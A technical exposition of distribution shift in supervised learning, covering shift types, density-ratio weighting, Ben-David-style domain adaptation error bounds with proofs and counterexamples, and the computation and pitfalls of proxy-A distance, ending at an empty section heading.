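# Distribution shift and the failure of supervised models under future and counterfactual conditions

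## What changes between training and use

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program builds a predictive rule from past cases with known outcomes. Each case pairs an input (a patient's age and blood pressure, the pixels of a photograph) with an outcome (a later stroke, the word "cat"). Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its predictions come close to the recorded outcomes. The trained model then takes a new input and predicts the outcome, often with a probability.

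A model can match its training cases and still predict badly, because it may have fit accidents of those particular cases. To guard against this, practitioners set aside part of the data before training and measure the error only on that part. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. For categorical outcomes, the error is usually the share of wrong predictions. For numerical outcomes, it is often the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and outcome.

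The held-out error is a fair guide to later error only if the later cases come from the same distribution, meaning the same set of probabilities with which inputs and outcomes turn up together. Most learning theory takes this for granted. Sugiyama and Kawanabe, in *Introduction and Problem Formulation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on the subject, point to robot control, brain-signal analysis and bioinformatics as fields where it fails. The source distribution is the one from which the training data came, and the target distribution is the one the model meets in use, for instance next year's cases. Distribution shift is any difference between them. An in-sample error, as the term is used here, is an error on held-out data from the source distribution. (Statisticians often reserve the term for error on the very cases used in fitting, which is a different and more flattering number.)

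A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases it assigns a probability of 0.8 turn out positive. Calibration, like error, depends on both the model and the data distribution, so a model calibrated on source data can be miscalibrated on target data.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of an input x and an outcome y is the product of p(x), how common each input is, and p(y|x), how likely each outcome is given the input. It is also the product of p(y) and p(x|y). The standard types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

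In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Amos Storkey gives an example in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A model predicts the risk of lung cancer within five years from recent smoking habits, and then a public smoking ban changes how much people smoke. There are fewer heavy smokers, but if we ignore passive smoking and other complications, as Storkey does, the risk to someone who still smokes 20 cigarettes a day is unchanged.

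Under label shift, the outcomes change in frequency while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. The usual example is diagnosis during an epidemic, since a disease produces the same symptoms whether it is rare or common. Suppose 90% of people with flu have a fever and 10% of people without flu do. If 5% of patients have flu, the probability that a patient with a fever has flu is 0.32. If 30% have flu, that probability rises to 0.79. So p(y|x) changes under label shift too, but the change follows entirely from the new prevalence, and anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct the model by substituting it for the old one.

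Concept shift is a change in the probability of an outcome given the same input. In its pure form, the distribution of inputs stays the same. Sometimes the cause is a new definition of the outcome. In 1997 the diagnostic threshold for diabetes fell from a fasting glucose of 140 milligrams per decilitre to 126, a change marked on a chart in Sontag's lecture *Dataset Shift*. A patient with a reading of 130 did not count as diabetic in 1996 but did in 1998, so a model trained on the earlier records would misclassify every such patient after the change.

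These are idealisations, and real shifts mix them. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, trace the mixing to hidden confounders, unrecorded variables that influence both the input and the outcome. If an unrecorded variable acts only on the inputs, and the inputs produce the outcome, a change in that variable causes pure covariate shift. If it acts only on the outcome, and the outcome produces the inputs, the change causes pure label shift. A change in a variable that acts on both can cause covariate, label and concept shift at once. In a small simulation, they varied the average level of the hidden variable across several environments. The outcome rose with the input within every environment, but a straight line fitted to the pooled data sloped downwards.

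How often this happens depends on the kind of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) contrasts image recognition, where the inputs shift but people still label a given picture the same way, with tables of social and economic data, where p(y|x) itself often shifts because the columns omit variables that matter. For medicine, *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes joint shifts as "more common than not". Much of the theory therefore assumes an easier case, pure covariate shift.

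### How much anyone knows about the target

What a modeller can do about a shift depends on what information about the target exists at the time.

Distribution shift is easiest to handle when the modeller has inputs from the target setting, even without their outcomes. For example, a hospital about to adopt a model trained elsewhere has its own patients' records but does not yet know who will fall ill. Researchers call this problem domain adaptation. The modeller can compare the two sets of inputs directly, for example with proxy-A distance, which measures how easily a classifier can tell them apart. But inputs alone cannot show whether their relationship to the outcomes has changed. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of an online deep-learning textbook, gives the extreme example of a world in which the pictures stay exactly the same but every cat is now a dog and every dog a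 cat.

Forecasting is harder because the target lies in the future and has produced no data. Prediction without target samples is called domain generalisation, and it must rely on an assumption about what will stay stable. Results so far are not encouraging. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites a test on intensive-care records in which several leading methods failed to improve predictions of in-hospital death at hospitals outside the training set.

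Counterfactual conditions are those that would hold if someone acted differently from how people acted in the training data. The same textbook section gives the hypothetical example of a lender whose model has learned to associate Oxford shoes with repayment and trainers with default. Once the lender starts approving loans on that basis, applicants buy Oxfords without becoming more creditworthy. Unlike future data, which arrive in time, data on a policy arrive only if somebody adopts it, and adopting it may change the relation the model relies on.

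All of these positions require some assumption. Sontag uses the title "An Impossible Problem" for a slide on the general task of doing well on a target about which nothing further is known.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

A constructed example shows how much damage covariate shift can do by itself. The outcome is exactly y = x², and the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The modeller fits a straight line by least squares. Its slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line must also pass through the averages, 1/2 for x and 1/3 for x², so the intercept is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6 and the fitted line is y = x − 1/6.

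On held-out cases between 0 and 1, this line has a root-mean-square error of 0.075, which most people would accept for outcomes that run from 0 to 1. If the inputs move to the interval from 1 to 2, the error rises to 1.16, over fifteen times the error between 0 and 1, because the gap between curve and line is x² − x + 1/6, which grows from 1/6 at x = 1 to more than 2 at x = 2. With inputs between 2 and 3, the error is 4.16. The rule linking x to y never changed, so this is purely covariate shift.

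The model fails because least squares was fitted to source data, not because the model is a straight line. On the target interval from 1 to 2, the line y = 3x − 13/6 has an error of 0.075, the same as the original line's error on the source data.

A closer fit to the source data does not help either. A nearest-neighbour model predicts, for any new input, the outcome of the most similar training case. With plenty of source data, its in-sample error is close to zero. For every input above 1, though, the most similar training case is near x = 1, so the model always predicts about 1. Its error between 1 and 2 is 1.59, worse than the straight line's, so choosing between the two models by in-sample error would pick the wrong one.

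### Weighting by the density ratio

In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), Hidetoshi Shimodaira worked out when covariate shift can be corrected. The modeller multiplies each training case's loss by the density ratio w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x), which is how much more common an input is in the target than in the source, and then fits as before. This works because averaging the weighted loss over the source means integrating p_source(x) · [p_target(x) / p_source(x)] · loss(x). The source density cancels, leaving the average loss over the target.

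Shimodaira showed that the best weighting depends on whether the model class contains the true rule. If it does not, as straight lines do not contain x², the ordinary fit finds the best model for the source, which is generally the wrong one for the target. The density ratio is then the optimal weight in the limit of large samples. If the class does contain the true rule, the ordinary unweighted fit is optimal and weighting only wastes data. A quadratic fitted to the example above would recover y = x² from the interval between 0 and 1 and predict perfectly everywhere.

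The table lists root-mean-square errors on four targets for the straight line with the weights applied. Source inputs lie between 0 and 1 in every case.

| Target inputs | Ordinary line | Line fitted with density-ratio weights | Best possible line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.075 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.16 | undetermined | 0.075 |
| 2 to 3 | 4.16 | undetermined | 0.075 |

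When the target lies entirely inside the source range, weighting finds the best line and cuts the error to a quarter. When half the target lies outside, weighting achieves only part of the possible improvement. When the whole target lies beyond 1, every source case receives weight zero, so the weighted error is zero for every line and the procedure cannot choose among them. Equivalently, the density ratio is infinite at target points where the source density is zero. Sugiyama and Kawanabe rule this out by assuming that the ratio is finite everywhere. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much later work either makes a similar assumption or supposes that the ratio is known exactly.

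Even with good overlap, meaning a region of inputs that is reasonably common in both source and target, weighting makes the fit vary more from sample to sample, because it relies on fewer cases. Kanamori and Shimodaira, in the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, generated 100 noisy cases from a cubic curve, with source inputs centred on 0.5 and target inputs centred on 0 and more tightly bunched. Their weighted line was close to the one they got by fitting 100 fresh cases from the target. To limit the added variance, they raised the ratio to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). By their criterion, 0.56 gave the best balance between bias and variance.

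Storkey disputes what the weighting achieves, arguing that a correct model of p(y|x) needs no adjustment when p(x) changes and that weighting only helps a model that is too simple to focus on the inputs where it does well. The benefit is computational, and a richer model would not need the weighting. Sontag gives the theorem behind this argument. If p(y|x) is unchanged and the source density is positive wherever the target density is, a sufficiently flexible method with unlimited source data reaches the lowest possible error on the target. Sontag adds that nobody has unlimited data, so people use restricted models and face Shimodaira's problem. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) found that the question still lacked systematic study for very large and flexible models whose class does not contain the true function. The disagreement matters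 less than it seems for forecasting, because weighting and richer models both need source data in the region where the target lies. Weighting also needs target inputs to estimate the ratio, and a forecaster does not have them.

Without overlap, the usual definition of concept shift also breaks down, as Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. That definition compares p(y|x) in the source with p(y|x) in the target, but where the source never produces an input, its p(y|x) can take any value without contradicting the source distribution. In the example, a rule that equals x² up to 1 and stays flat afterwards would have generated exactly the same training data. We can say that the rule never changed only because the example defines it for every x. With real data and no overlap, attributing a forecasting failure to covariate shift alone relies on an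 assumption that cannot be tested with any amount of source data.

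## Theory: what a distance between distributions says about error

When the source covers every input that the target can produce, the effect of covariate shift on a model's error has an exact formula. Let ℓ(x) be the model's expected error on inputs of kind x, such as the chance that it misclassifies a patient of a given age and blood pressure. Under covariate shift, ℓ(x) is the same in source and target, because neither the model nor p(y|x) has changed. The source error is the average of ℓ(x) over the source. The target error is the average of w(x)ℓ(x) over the source, where w is the density ratio, by the same cancellation that justifies weighting. Subtracting one from the other gives

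target error − source error = E_source[(w(x) − 1) · ℓ(x)].

The density ratio always averages 1 over the source, so the right-hand side is the covariance, under the source, of the density ratio and the model's error. Error rises if the inputs that become more common are ones the model handles badly, and falls if they are ones it handles well. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) derive the formula in the appendix to *When to Trust a PFN*, a paper on prior-fitted networks, which are pretrained models for tabular data. Their density ratio depends on the outcome as well as the input, so the formula also covers label shift and concept shift, as long as the source can produce every combination of input and outcome that the target can.

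### Equal shifts with opposite effects

Suppose a model's error rate differs across three age groups, and two shifts each move 20% of all cases from one group to another.

| Group | Model's error | Share in source | Share after shift A | Share after shift B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 2% | 25% | 5% | 45% |
| Middle-aged | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Old | 30% | 25% | 45% | 5% |
| **Overall error** | | **13%** | **18.6%** | **7.4%** |

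Shift A is harmful and shift B is benign, but they are equally large and involve the same two groups, so a measure of size alone cannot distinguish them.

The covariance is also the product of the standard deviation of the density ratio, the standard deviation of the model's error across inputs, and the correlation between the two. A distance between distributions measures something like the first. If a model is equally accurate everywhere, the second is zero and no covariate shift within the source's range can change its overall error. The correlation can also be zero, as it was when all the inputs to the straight line fitted to y = x² moved to the upper half of the source range. The line did no worse because its squared error is symmetric around x = 0.5.

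The formula also implies that if no input is more than five times as common in the target as in the source, the target error is at most five times the source error. In principle, a modeller can estimate every quantity involved from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. All of this depends on overlap between the source and target inputs, as weighting does.

### Distances that finite samples can measure

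Density ratios are hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions. A distance between distributions requires estimating only one number, which summarizes how two sets of inputs differ without using any model's errors.

The obvious candidate is total variation, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any region of inputs. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.2 for both shifts in the table. Covariate shift cannot change an error rate by more than the total variation. At worst, all the probability that moves comes from inputs where the model is never wrong and goes to inputs where it is always wrong. (Nguyen and colleagues allow for twice that change, but the factor of two is unnecessary.)

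We cannot estimate total variation from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions. Suppose the inputs are continuous, and we draw two samples of 1,000 cases from the same distribution. No value turns up twice, so the region made up of the first sample's 1,000 values contains all of the first sample and none of the second. The total variation computed from the samples is therefore 1, although the true value is 0.

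*Detecting Change in Data Streams* (Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke, 2004) cites a theorem by Batu and colleagues on how large a sample is needed to tell two distributions apart. When inputs can take n possible values, some pairs of distributions have a total variation of at least 1/3 but are very unlikely to be distinguished by samples smaller than about n^(2/3). With a billion possible values, that threshold is on the order of a million. For continuous inputs, no fixed sample size is enough. Total variation also counts differences that nobody cares about. Two distributions could differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5 and still be 0.2 apart (on a scale that doubles the definition above).

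Kifer and colleagues wanted to detect when the process behind a stream of data had changed, and their solution was to compare fewer regions. The user picks a collection 𝒜 of regions that matter, such as all rectangles on a map, and the A-distance is

d_𝒜(P, P′) = 2 · max |P(A) − P′(A)|, taken over all regions A in 𝒜.

If the inputs are single numbers and each region is everything below some cut-off, the A-distance is twice the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard measure of the gap between two samples. In *Domain Adaptation*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) trace the idea of the A-distance to a 1996 work by Devroye and colleagues.

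Samples are enough to estimate the A-distance because a limited collection of sets cannot pick out every possible group of sample points. Learning theorists measure this limit with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a collection can split into two groups in every possible way. Cut-offs on a line have a VC dimension of 1, since no cut-off can put the higher of two points below it and the lower one above. If the VC dimension is finite, the distance between two samples approaches the true distance between the distributions as the samples grow, at a rate that does not depend on how many values the inputs can take.

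### From regions to models

A binary classifier defines a region, the set of inputs for which it predicts 1. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009; later papers cite the 2010 print date) defines the H-divergence d_H as the A-distance over all regions defined in this way by models in a class H. One can estimate it by training a domain classifier from H to tell source inputs from target inputs.

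The H-divergence depends on the choice of H. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues observed in 2019 that the divergence between any two distributions is zero if H contains only the two constant predictions. If H contains every possible rule, the divergence is again total variation, up to the factor of two.

Bounding a model's error requires a slightly different set of regions. Let h be the model in use and h* another model in H known to do well. The inputs where h is wrong but h* is right all lie in the region where the two disagree, so the bound depends on how much more common that region becomes. The HΔH-divergence, d_HΔH, is the A-distance taken over the disagreement regions of all pairs of models in H. For cut-offs on a line, each region of H is everything below a point, while each disagreement region is an interval between two points.

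### The 2010 bound and its proof

Write ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) for the source and target error of a model h, and ε_S(h, h′) and ε_T(h, h′) for the probability that two models disagree on a source or target input. Let h* be the model in H with the smallest sum of source and target error, and call that smallest sum λ, the joint error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ + 4√[(2d·log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m].

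Here d is the VC dimension of H, and d_HΔH is the distance estimated from m unlabelled inputs from each distribution. The square root term allows for sampling error in that estimate.

The proof uses a triangle inequality for binary classification. If two labellings disagree on an input, any third labelling disagrees with at least one of them.

1. ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*). Whenever h is wrong on a target case, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree.
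2. ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + |ε_T(h, h*) − ε_S(h, h*)|. The disagreement on the target is at most the disagreement on the source plus the difference between them.
3. |ε_T(h, h*) − ε_S(h, h*)| ≤ ½ d_HΔH. The region where h and h* disagree is one of those over which d_HΔH takes its maximum. The ½ cancels the 2 in the definition.
4. ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). If the two models disagree on a source case, at least one of them is wrong.
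5. Together these give ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two terms add up to λ.

Replacing the true divergence with its estimate adds the sampling term. The proof does not require covariate shift, since any change in p(y|x) enters through λ.

An earlier version of the theorem, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006), had a gap at the third step. It bounded the change in disagreement by d_H, but the region where two models disagree may not be one that any single model in H marks out.

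A small example shows that the gap matters. Suppose each patient has two blood markers, x and y, and each marker is high in half of all patients. In the source the markers always match, and in the target they never do. H contains just two models, "positive if x is high" and "positive if y is high", and the true outcome is positive exactly when x is high. Each model predicts positive for half the patients in both distributions, so d_H is 0. The model based on x is always right, so λ is 0. The model based on y makes no errors on the source but is wrong about every target patient, even though the 2006 theorem implies that its target error should be 0. The two models agree on every source patient and disagree on every target patient, so d_HΔH is 2, and the 2010 bound correctly allows an error of 1.

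### How much the bound is worth in practice

The joint error λ is the largest obstacle to using the bound, because estimating it takes labelled target data. Ben-David and colleagues admit that anyone with enough such data would not need to adapt a source model. In their experiments on classifying product reviews as positive or negative, they judged λ small enough to ignore. That is plausible, because words like "excellent" and "awful" mean much the same in reviews of books and of kitchenware, but it is a judgement about the subject matter that cannot be checked with unlabelled data. The 2006 paper noted that a labelling rule can agree with a model in H throughout the source and be far from every model in H on the target. It set such cases aside as unrealistic, on the grounds that real labelling rules tend to be similarly simple in both places. In forecasts about a changed economy or climate,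 much of the dispute is over whether that assumption holds.

A richer class of models does not avoid the problem. It may lower λ, but it can only raise d_HΔH, because it adds regions where two models disagree. If H contains every possible rule and the outcome is a fixed function of the input, then under covariate shift λ is zero and d_HΔH is twice the total variation, which cannot be measured from any finite sample.

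The bound is also very loose. If models in H can separate source from target perfectly, ½ d_HΔH is 1, so the bound is at least 1, the largest possible error. It stops being useful well before that. If a domain classifier from H is right 90% of the time on equal numbers of source and target inputs, ½ d_HΔH is at least 0.8 (assuming H includes a constant prediction), while guessing labels by coin flip has an error of 0.5.

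The sampling term can be even worse. The review experiments used between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews for each type of product and linear classifiers with 1,600 features, which have a VC dimension of 1,601. With 5,000 reviews from each distribution and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is about 9.7. Reducing it to 0.1 would take almost 100 million reviews from each. Ben-David and colleagues left this term out of their calculations and described their data as "much too small for the bound to yield meaningful numerical results".

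The upper bound on target error is also hard to compute. It requires a value at least as large as d_HΔH, but a trained domain classifier gives one that is too small, sampling error aside. The classifier may not be the best in H, since finding the best linear classifier is intractable in general. Even the best one measures d_H, which for these classifiers is no larger than d_HΔH. Putting the domain classifier's result into the formula therefore does not give a guaranteed upper bound.

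Even an exactly computed upper bound would not predict the target error. In the blood-marker example, both models have zero source error and the same d_HΔH and λ, so they share a bound of 1, but one has a target error of 0 and the other of 1. Nguyen and colleagues report a case from real tabular data, where the task was to predict who has a high income. Accuracy was 9.4 percentage points higher on the shifted cases, which came from women. They suggest that this is because fewer women in the data had high incomes, which makes "low income" a safer guess. A detector based on H-divergence still correctly flagged the change in distribution in essentially every trial, even though the change was benign.

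Mansour and colleagues proposed a different bound, partly because they found that this one "might become vacuous" at moderate error rates. Their bound replaces λ with the target error of the best target model plus the disagreement on source inputs between the best source model and the best target model. If H contains only one model and the labelling rule does not change, their bound is that model's target error plus the distance, and the 2010 bound is larger by twice the model's source error. Their bound still depends on the best target model, which nobody can identify without target labels.

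They also generalised d_HΔH to numerical predictions with the discrepancy distance, which is the largest change, from source to target, in the average loss between any two models in H. Their estimates of it assume that the models' predictions are bounded, because otherwise the discrepancy can be infinite, as it is for unrestricted straight lines in the y = x² example. Two lines that are close between 0 and 1 can be further apart between 1 and 2, and scaling up the gap between them increases the change in loss without limit.

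### Why no algorithm can remove the assumptions

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that an algorithm cannot in general do without a small distance or a small λ, even if it uses the target inputs as well as fitting the source. They considered three assumptions: a small d_HΔH, a small λ, and covariate shift. An algorithm succeeds if, with high probability, its target error is close to that of the best model in H, using sample sizes chosen in advance for all problems that meet the assumptions. Without target labels, no algorithm succeeds in this sense under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions.

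Their example for the first pair of assumptions alternates source and target cases along a line. With 2,000 evenly spaced points numbered from 0, the target is the 1,000 even-numbered points, all with outcome 1, and the source is the 1,000 odd-numbered points, all with outcome 0. The models in H predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The numbers of odd and even points in any interval differ by at most one, so d_HΔH is only 0.002. Covariate shift holds because no point has one outcome in the source and another in the target. Yet a model that makes no errors on the source is wrong on at least 999 of the 1,000 target points. The bound still holds because λ is 0.999.

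In a second hypothetical world, the target outcomes are all 0. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target inputs are the same in both worlds, so an algorithm cannot distinguish between them. Each prediction it makes for a target point is right in exactly one of the two worlds. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

The blood markers illustrate the other pair of assumptions. If the outcome depended on y instead of x, the source data would be the same, since the markers always match there, but the correct predictions for the target would all be reversed. Covariate shift holds and λ is 0 in both cases, yet no algorithm can determine which marker to use.

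In both examples the source and target have no inputs in common, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that the same failure can occur when they overlap. If every missing point is given a small enough probability, samples of the chosen size will almost never contain any of those points. The covariance formula then applies, and its value is large because the density ratio is enormous exactly where the model fails. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, extends the negative results to problems with much stronger assumptions, including that some model in a small class fits the target perfectly. The total number of cases needed still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those cases can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often much cheaper to collect.

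Ben-David and colleagues also examined weighting the source sample to minimize its d_HΔH distance from the target sample. They constructed pairs of problems with indistinguishable data in which this weighting greatly improves the result for one problem and badly damages it for the other. A modeller therefore cannot tell from the inputs alone whether matching the samples has helped. This does not contradict Shimodaira's result, which concerns the true density ratio and large samples.

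These theorems concern the worst case, so they rule out a guarantee, but a particular model may still do well on a particular target. Forecasters lack inputs from the target distribution, which puts them in a weaker position than the algorithms in the theorems, which have them.

### When matching the inputs raises the error

When the distance is too large, the bound seems to suggest transforming the inputs into new features on which source and target look alike, while keeping the source error low. The 2006 paper recommended this, and it became the basis of domain-adversarial neural networks. In these, one network learns to predict from the features which distribution a case came from, while another learns features that make this prediction less accurate.

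*On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which matching the source and target input distributions does harm. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the outcome is 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the outcome is 1 below 1½. The rule "predict 1 between −½ and 1½" is right about every case in both. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so the distance between them is zero by any measure. But the outcome is now 1 in the upper half for the source and in the lower half for the target. The source and target errors of every model that uses the new feature add up to 1, so a model that fits the source perfectly is wrong about the whole target. The transformation has raised λ from 0 to 1.

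They also proved a lower bound for cases in which the outcomes differ in frequency between source and target. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1. If the outcome frequencies differ by at least as much as the features do, then

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ [d_JS(outcomes) − d_JS(features)]².

The proof uses the model's predictions to compare outcomes in the source and target. If a model uses only the features, its predictions cannot differ more between source and target than the features do. Within each distribution, the distance between predicted and true outcome frequencies is at most the square root of the error. By the triangle inequality, d_JS(outcomes) is at most d_JS(features) + √ε_S + √ε_T, and the bound follows by squaring.

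When the features have the same distribution in the source and the target, simple counting leads to the same conclusion as the formula but gives a tighter bound. Suppose half the source cases are positive but only 10% of the target cases are. The model must predict "positive" at the same rate in both. If that rate is 50%, it is wrong about at least 40% of the target cases, and if the rate is 10%, it is wrong about at least 40% of the source cases. Rates in between split the error between source and target, so the two error rates always add up to at least 0.4. The formula gives a lower bound of only 0.07 for the same case.

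This is a lower bound, so when outcome frequencies differ, better alignment raises the lowest possible joint error but not necessarily the actual error. If the errors added up to 0.7 before alignment, a floor of 0.4 still leaves room for improvement. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) reads more into the bound when it concludes that better alignment means worse joint error in this case and calls methods that rely on alignment "fundamentally flawed". When outcome frequencies match, the floor is zero, but the errors can still be large. In the example with the reversed halves, they add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) derives another lower bound that doesn't require outcome frequencies to differ and gives the correct value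 of 1 for that example. By that bound, the target error may be small or large even when the features match and the source error is minimal.

Zhao and colleagues also proposed an upper bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the source and target labelling rules, which is zero under covariate shift. They concluded that matching the inputs and fitting the source is then sufficient. The alternating points are a counterexample. The source and target have the same labelling rule, the source error is zero and the distance is tiny, yet the target error is close to 1. The bound does hold if H contains the labelling rules, but that is an assumption about the target, much like assuming a small λ.

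Their experiments with handwritten digits and house numbers fit the theory. They trained domain-adversarial networks on four pairs drawn from three image collections, in which the ten digits occur with different frequencies. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. These runs show that source accuracy can be a poor guide to when to stop training, but they do not isolate the cause of the decline, because the images differ in style as well as in digit frequencies. A small distance between learned features is weaker evidence of low target error than a small distance between the original inputs, because training made the feature distance small and may have raised λ.

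## How proxy-A distance is computed

Proxy-A distance (PAD) compares source and target inputs by training a classifier to tell them apart. Ben-David and colleagues introduced it in their 2006 paper to estimate the H-divergence with standard training methods. It requires only unlabelled inputs. The procedure has six steps.

1. Draw equal numbers of inputs from the source and the target.
2. Label each source input 0 and each target input 1.
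3. Shuffle the pooled inputs and set part of them aside.
4. Train a domain classifier on the rest to predict the label.
5. Measure its error e, the share of wrong predictions, on the inputs set aside.
6. Report PAD = 2(1 − 2e).

| Held-out error e | Correct predictions | PAD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% (coin flip) | 0 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 1.0 |
| 0.02 | 98% | 1.92 |

The formula comes from the definition of the A-distance. With equally sized samples, e is the average of the share of source inputs that the classifier labels "target" and the share of target inputs that it labels "source". So 1 − 2e is the share of target inputs labelled "target" minus the share of source inputs labelled "target". This is the difference between the target and source probabilities of one region of inputs, and the A-distance is twice the largest such difference.

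For shift A in the age-group example, the best rule labels old patients "target" and everyone else "source". It mislabels 25% of source patients and 55% of target patients, so e is 0.40 and PAD is 0.4, twice the total variation of 0.2. Shift B gives the same PAD.

Some papers, including *To Annotate or Not?* (Elsahar and Gallé, 2019), leave out the factor of 2, so their maximum is 1. All values below use the 0-to-2 scale. Neither scale has a natural threshold for calling two data sets similar, a problem that *The Data Representativeness Criterion* (2020) tries to solve. For comparison, a modeller can compute PAD between two random halves of the source, which should be close to 0, and between pairs of past years.

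### Why it is only a proxy

Training may not find the best domain classifier in the class. For linear classifiers, even approximating the lowest possible error is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The number of mistakes changes in jumps as the separating line moves, so there is no slope to guide training. Ben-David and colleagues instead minimized a smoother, convex penalty that is never lower than the error and is much easier to minimize, though the line that minimizes it may not make the fewest mistakes.

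The two blood markers, which always match in the source and never in the target, show how large the gap can be. A classifier that can check whether the markers match separates source from target perfectly, for a PAD of 2. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right, for instance by predicting "target" only when x is high and y is low, which gives an error of 0.25 and a PAD of 1. But the usual convex losses are lowest when both markers have zero weight, because each marker alone is equally common in source and target. A linear classifier trained in the usual way therefore performs about as well as chance, and its PAD is about 0.

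Apart from sampling error, PAD can underestimate the difference between two distributions but cannot overestimate it. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that half the PAD of any fixed classifier is at most the total variation. A high PAD is therefore good evidence of a large difference, but a low PAD may only mean that the classifier was weak. Because PAD can be too low, using it in the 2010 bound does not give a guarantee.

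### Choices that change the result

A more flexible domain classifier can find more differences between the domains but needs more training data. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) trained linear classifiers with a wide range of settings on half the pooled data, tested them on the other half and kept the lowest error. This favours classifiers that did well by chance, which raises PAD slightly. Testing the chosen classifier on a third portion of the data would avoid this. They also noted that PAD tends to rise with the number of features, and fixed the feature count at 100 when comparing networks.

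A small training set lowers PAD because the classifier learns less, and a small held-out set adds noise that can push PAD up or down. If the source and target distributions are identical, the standard deviation of PAD is about 2/√n for n held-out cases, or 0.2 for 100 cases and 0.02 for 10,000. Measuring the error on the training cases would distort PAD much more, because a flexible classifier can memorize them and reach a PAD of 2 without any shift. PAD can also be inflated if one patient's records appear in both the training and held-out sets, because the classifier can learn to recognize the patient.

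The simple formula can give the wrong value when the source and target samples differ in size. If 90% of the pooled inputs come from the source, a classifier that labels every input "source" has an error of 0.1, and the formula gives 1.6 even for identical distributions. Ganin and colleagues' general formula computes the error rate separately for source and target inputs, which gives the correct PAD of 0 for this classifier. Training also needs to weight the two samples equally, or the classifier may label nearly everything as the larger sample. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) avoids the problem by using the AUC, the probability that a random input from one group gets a higher score than a random input from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, but there is no general way to convert other values to PAD.

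Columns that reveal which data set a record came from can make the comparison meaningless. If last year's and this year's records include the date, the classifier can separate them by date alone. Elsahar and Gallé showed this by adding a source or target tag to the start of every product review. PAD rose to its maximum for every pair of data sets, although the tag was unrelated to whether a review was positive.

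A sensible rule is to give the domain classifier only the columns that the task model uses. If the task model uses the date, every future case lies outside its training range, and the high PAD correctly indicates a shift that could affect the model. The shift detector described in AutoGluon's *Components*, a documentation page for a machine learning library, helps find columns like the date by listing how much each feature contributed to telling the data sets apart.

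Text and images have no columns that can be dropped to remove irrelevant features. Elsahar and Gallé also computed PAD from the last layer of the task model, which should have discarded information the task does not need. With the artificial tags, PAD stayed at its maximum for two-layer models but was often lower for deeper ones, which may have learned to ignore the tag.

PAD can depend heavily on the choice of features. In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues compared 500,000 words of financial news with 500,000 words of biomedical abstracts. PAD was 1.80 on the original 3 million features, 0.22 after a random projection to 200 dimensions, and 0.21 after a projection designed to match words that play similar roles in the two collections. The random projection made the texts look alike by discarding information needed to label parts of speech. A model that used it mislabeled 56% of target words,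 compared with 22% for a model that used the designed projection.

PAD computed on internal features can also miss a harmful shift. For example, PAD computed on blood marker y alone is 0, even though the accuracy of the model that relies on y falls from 100% to 0%.

### Size and significance

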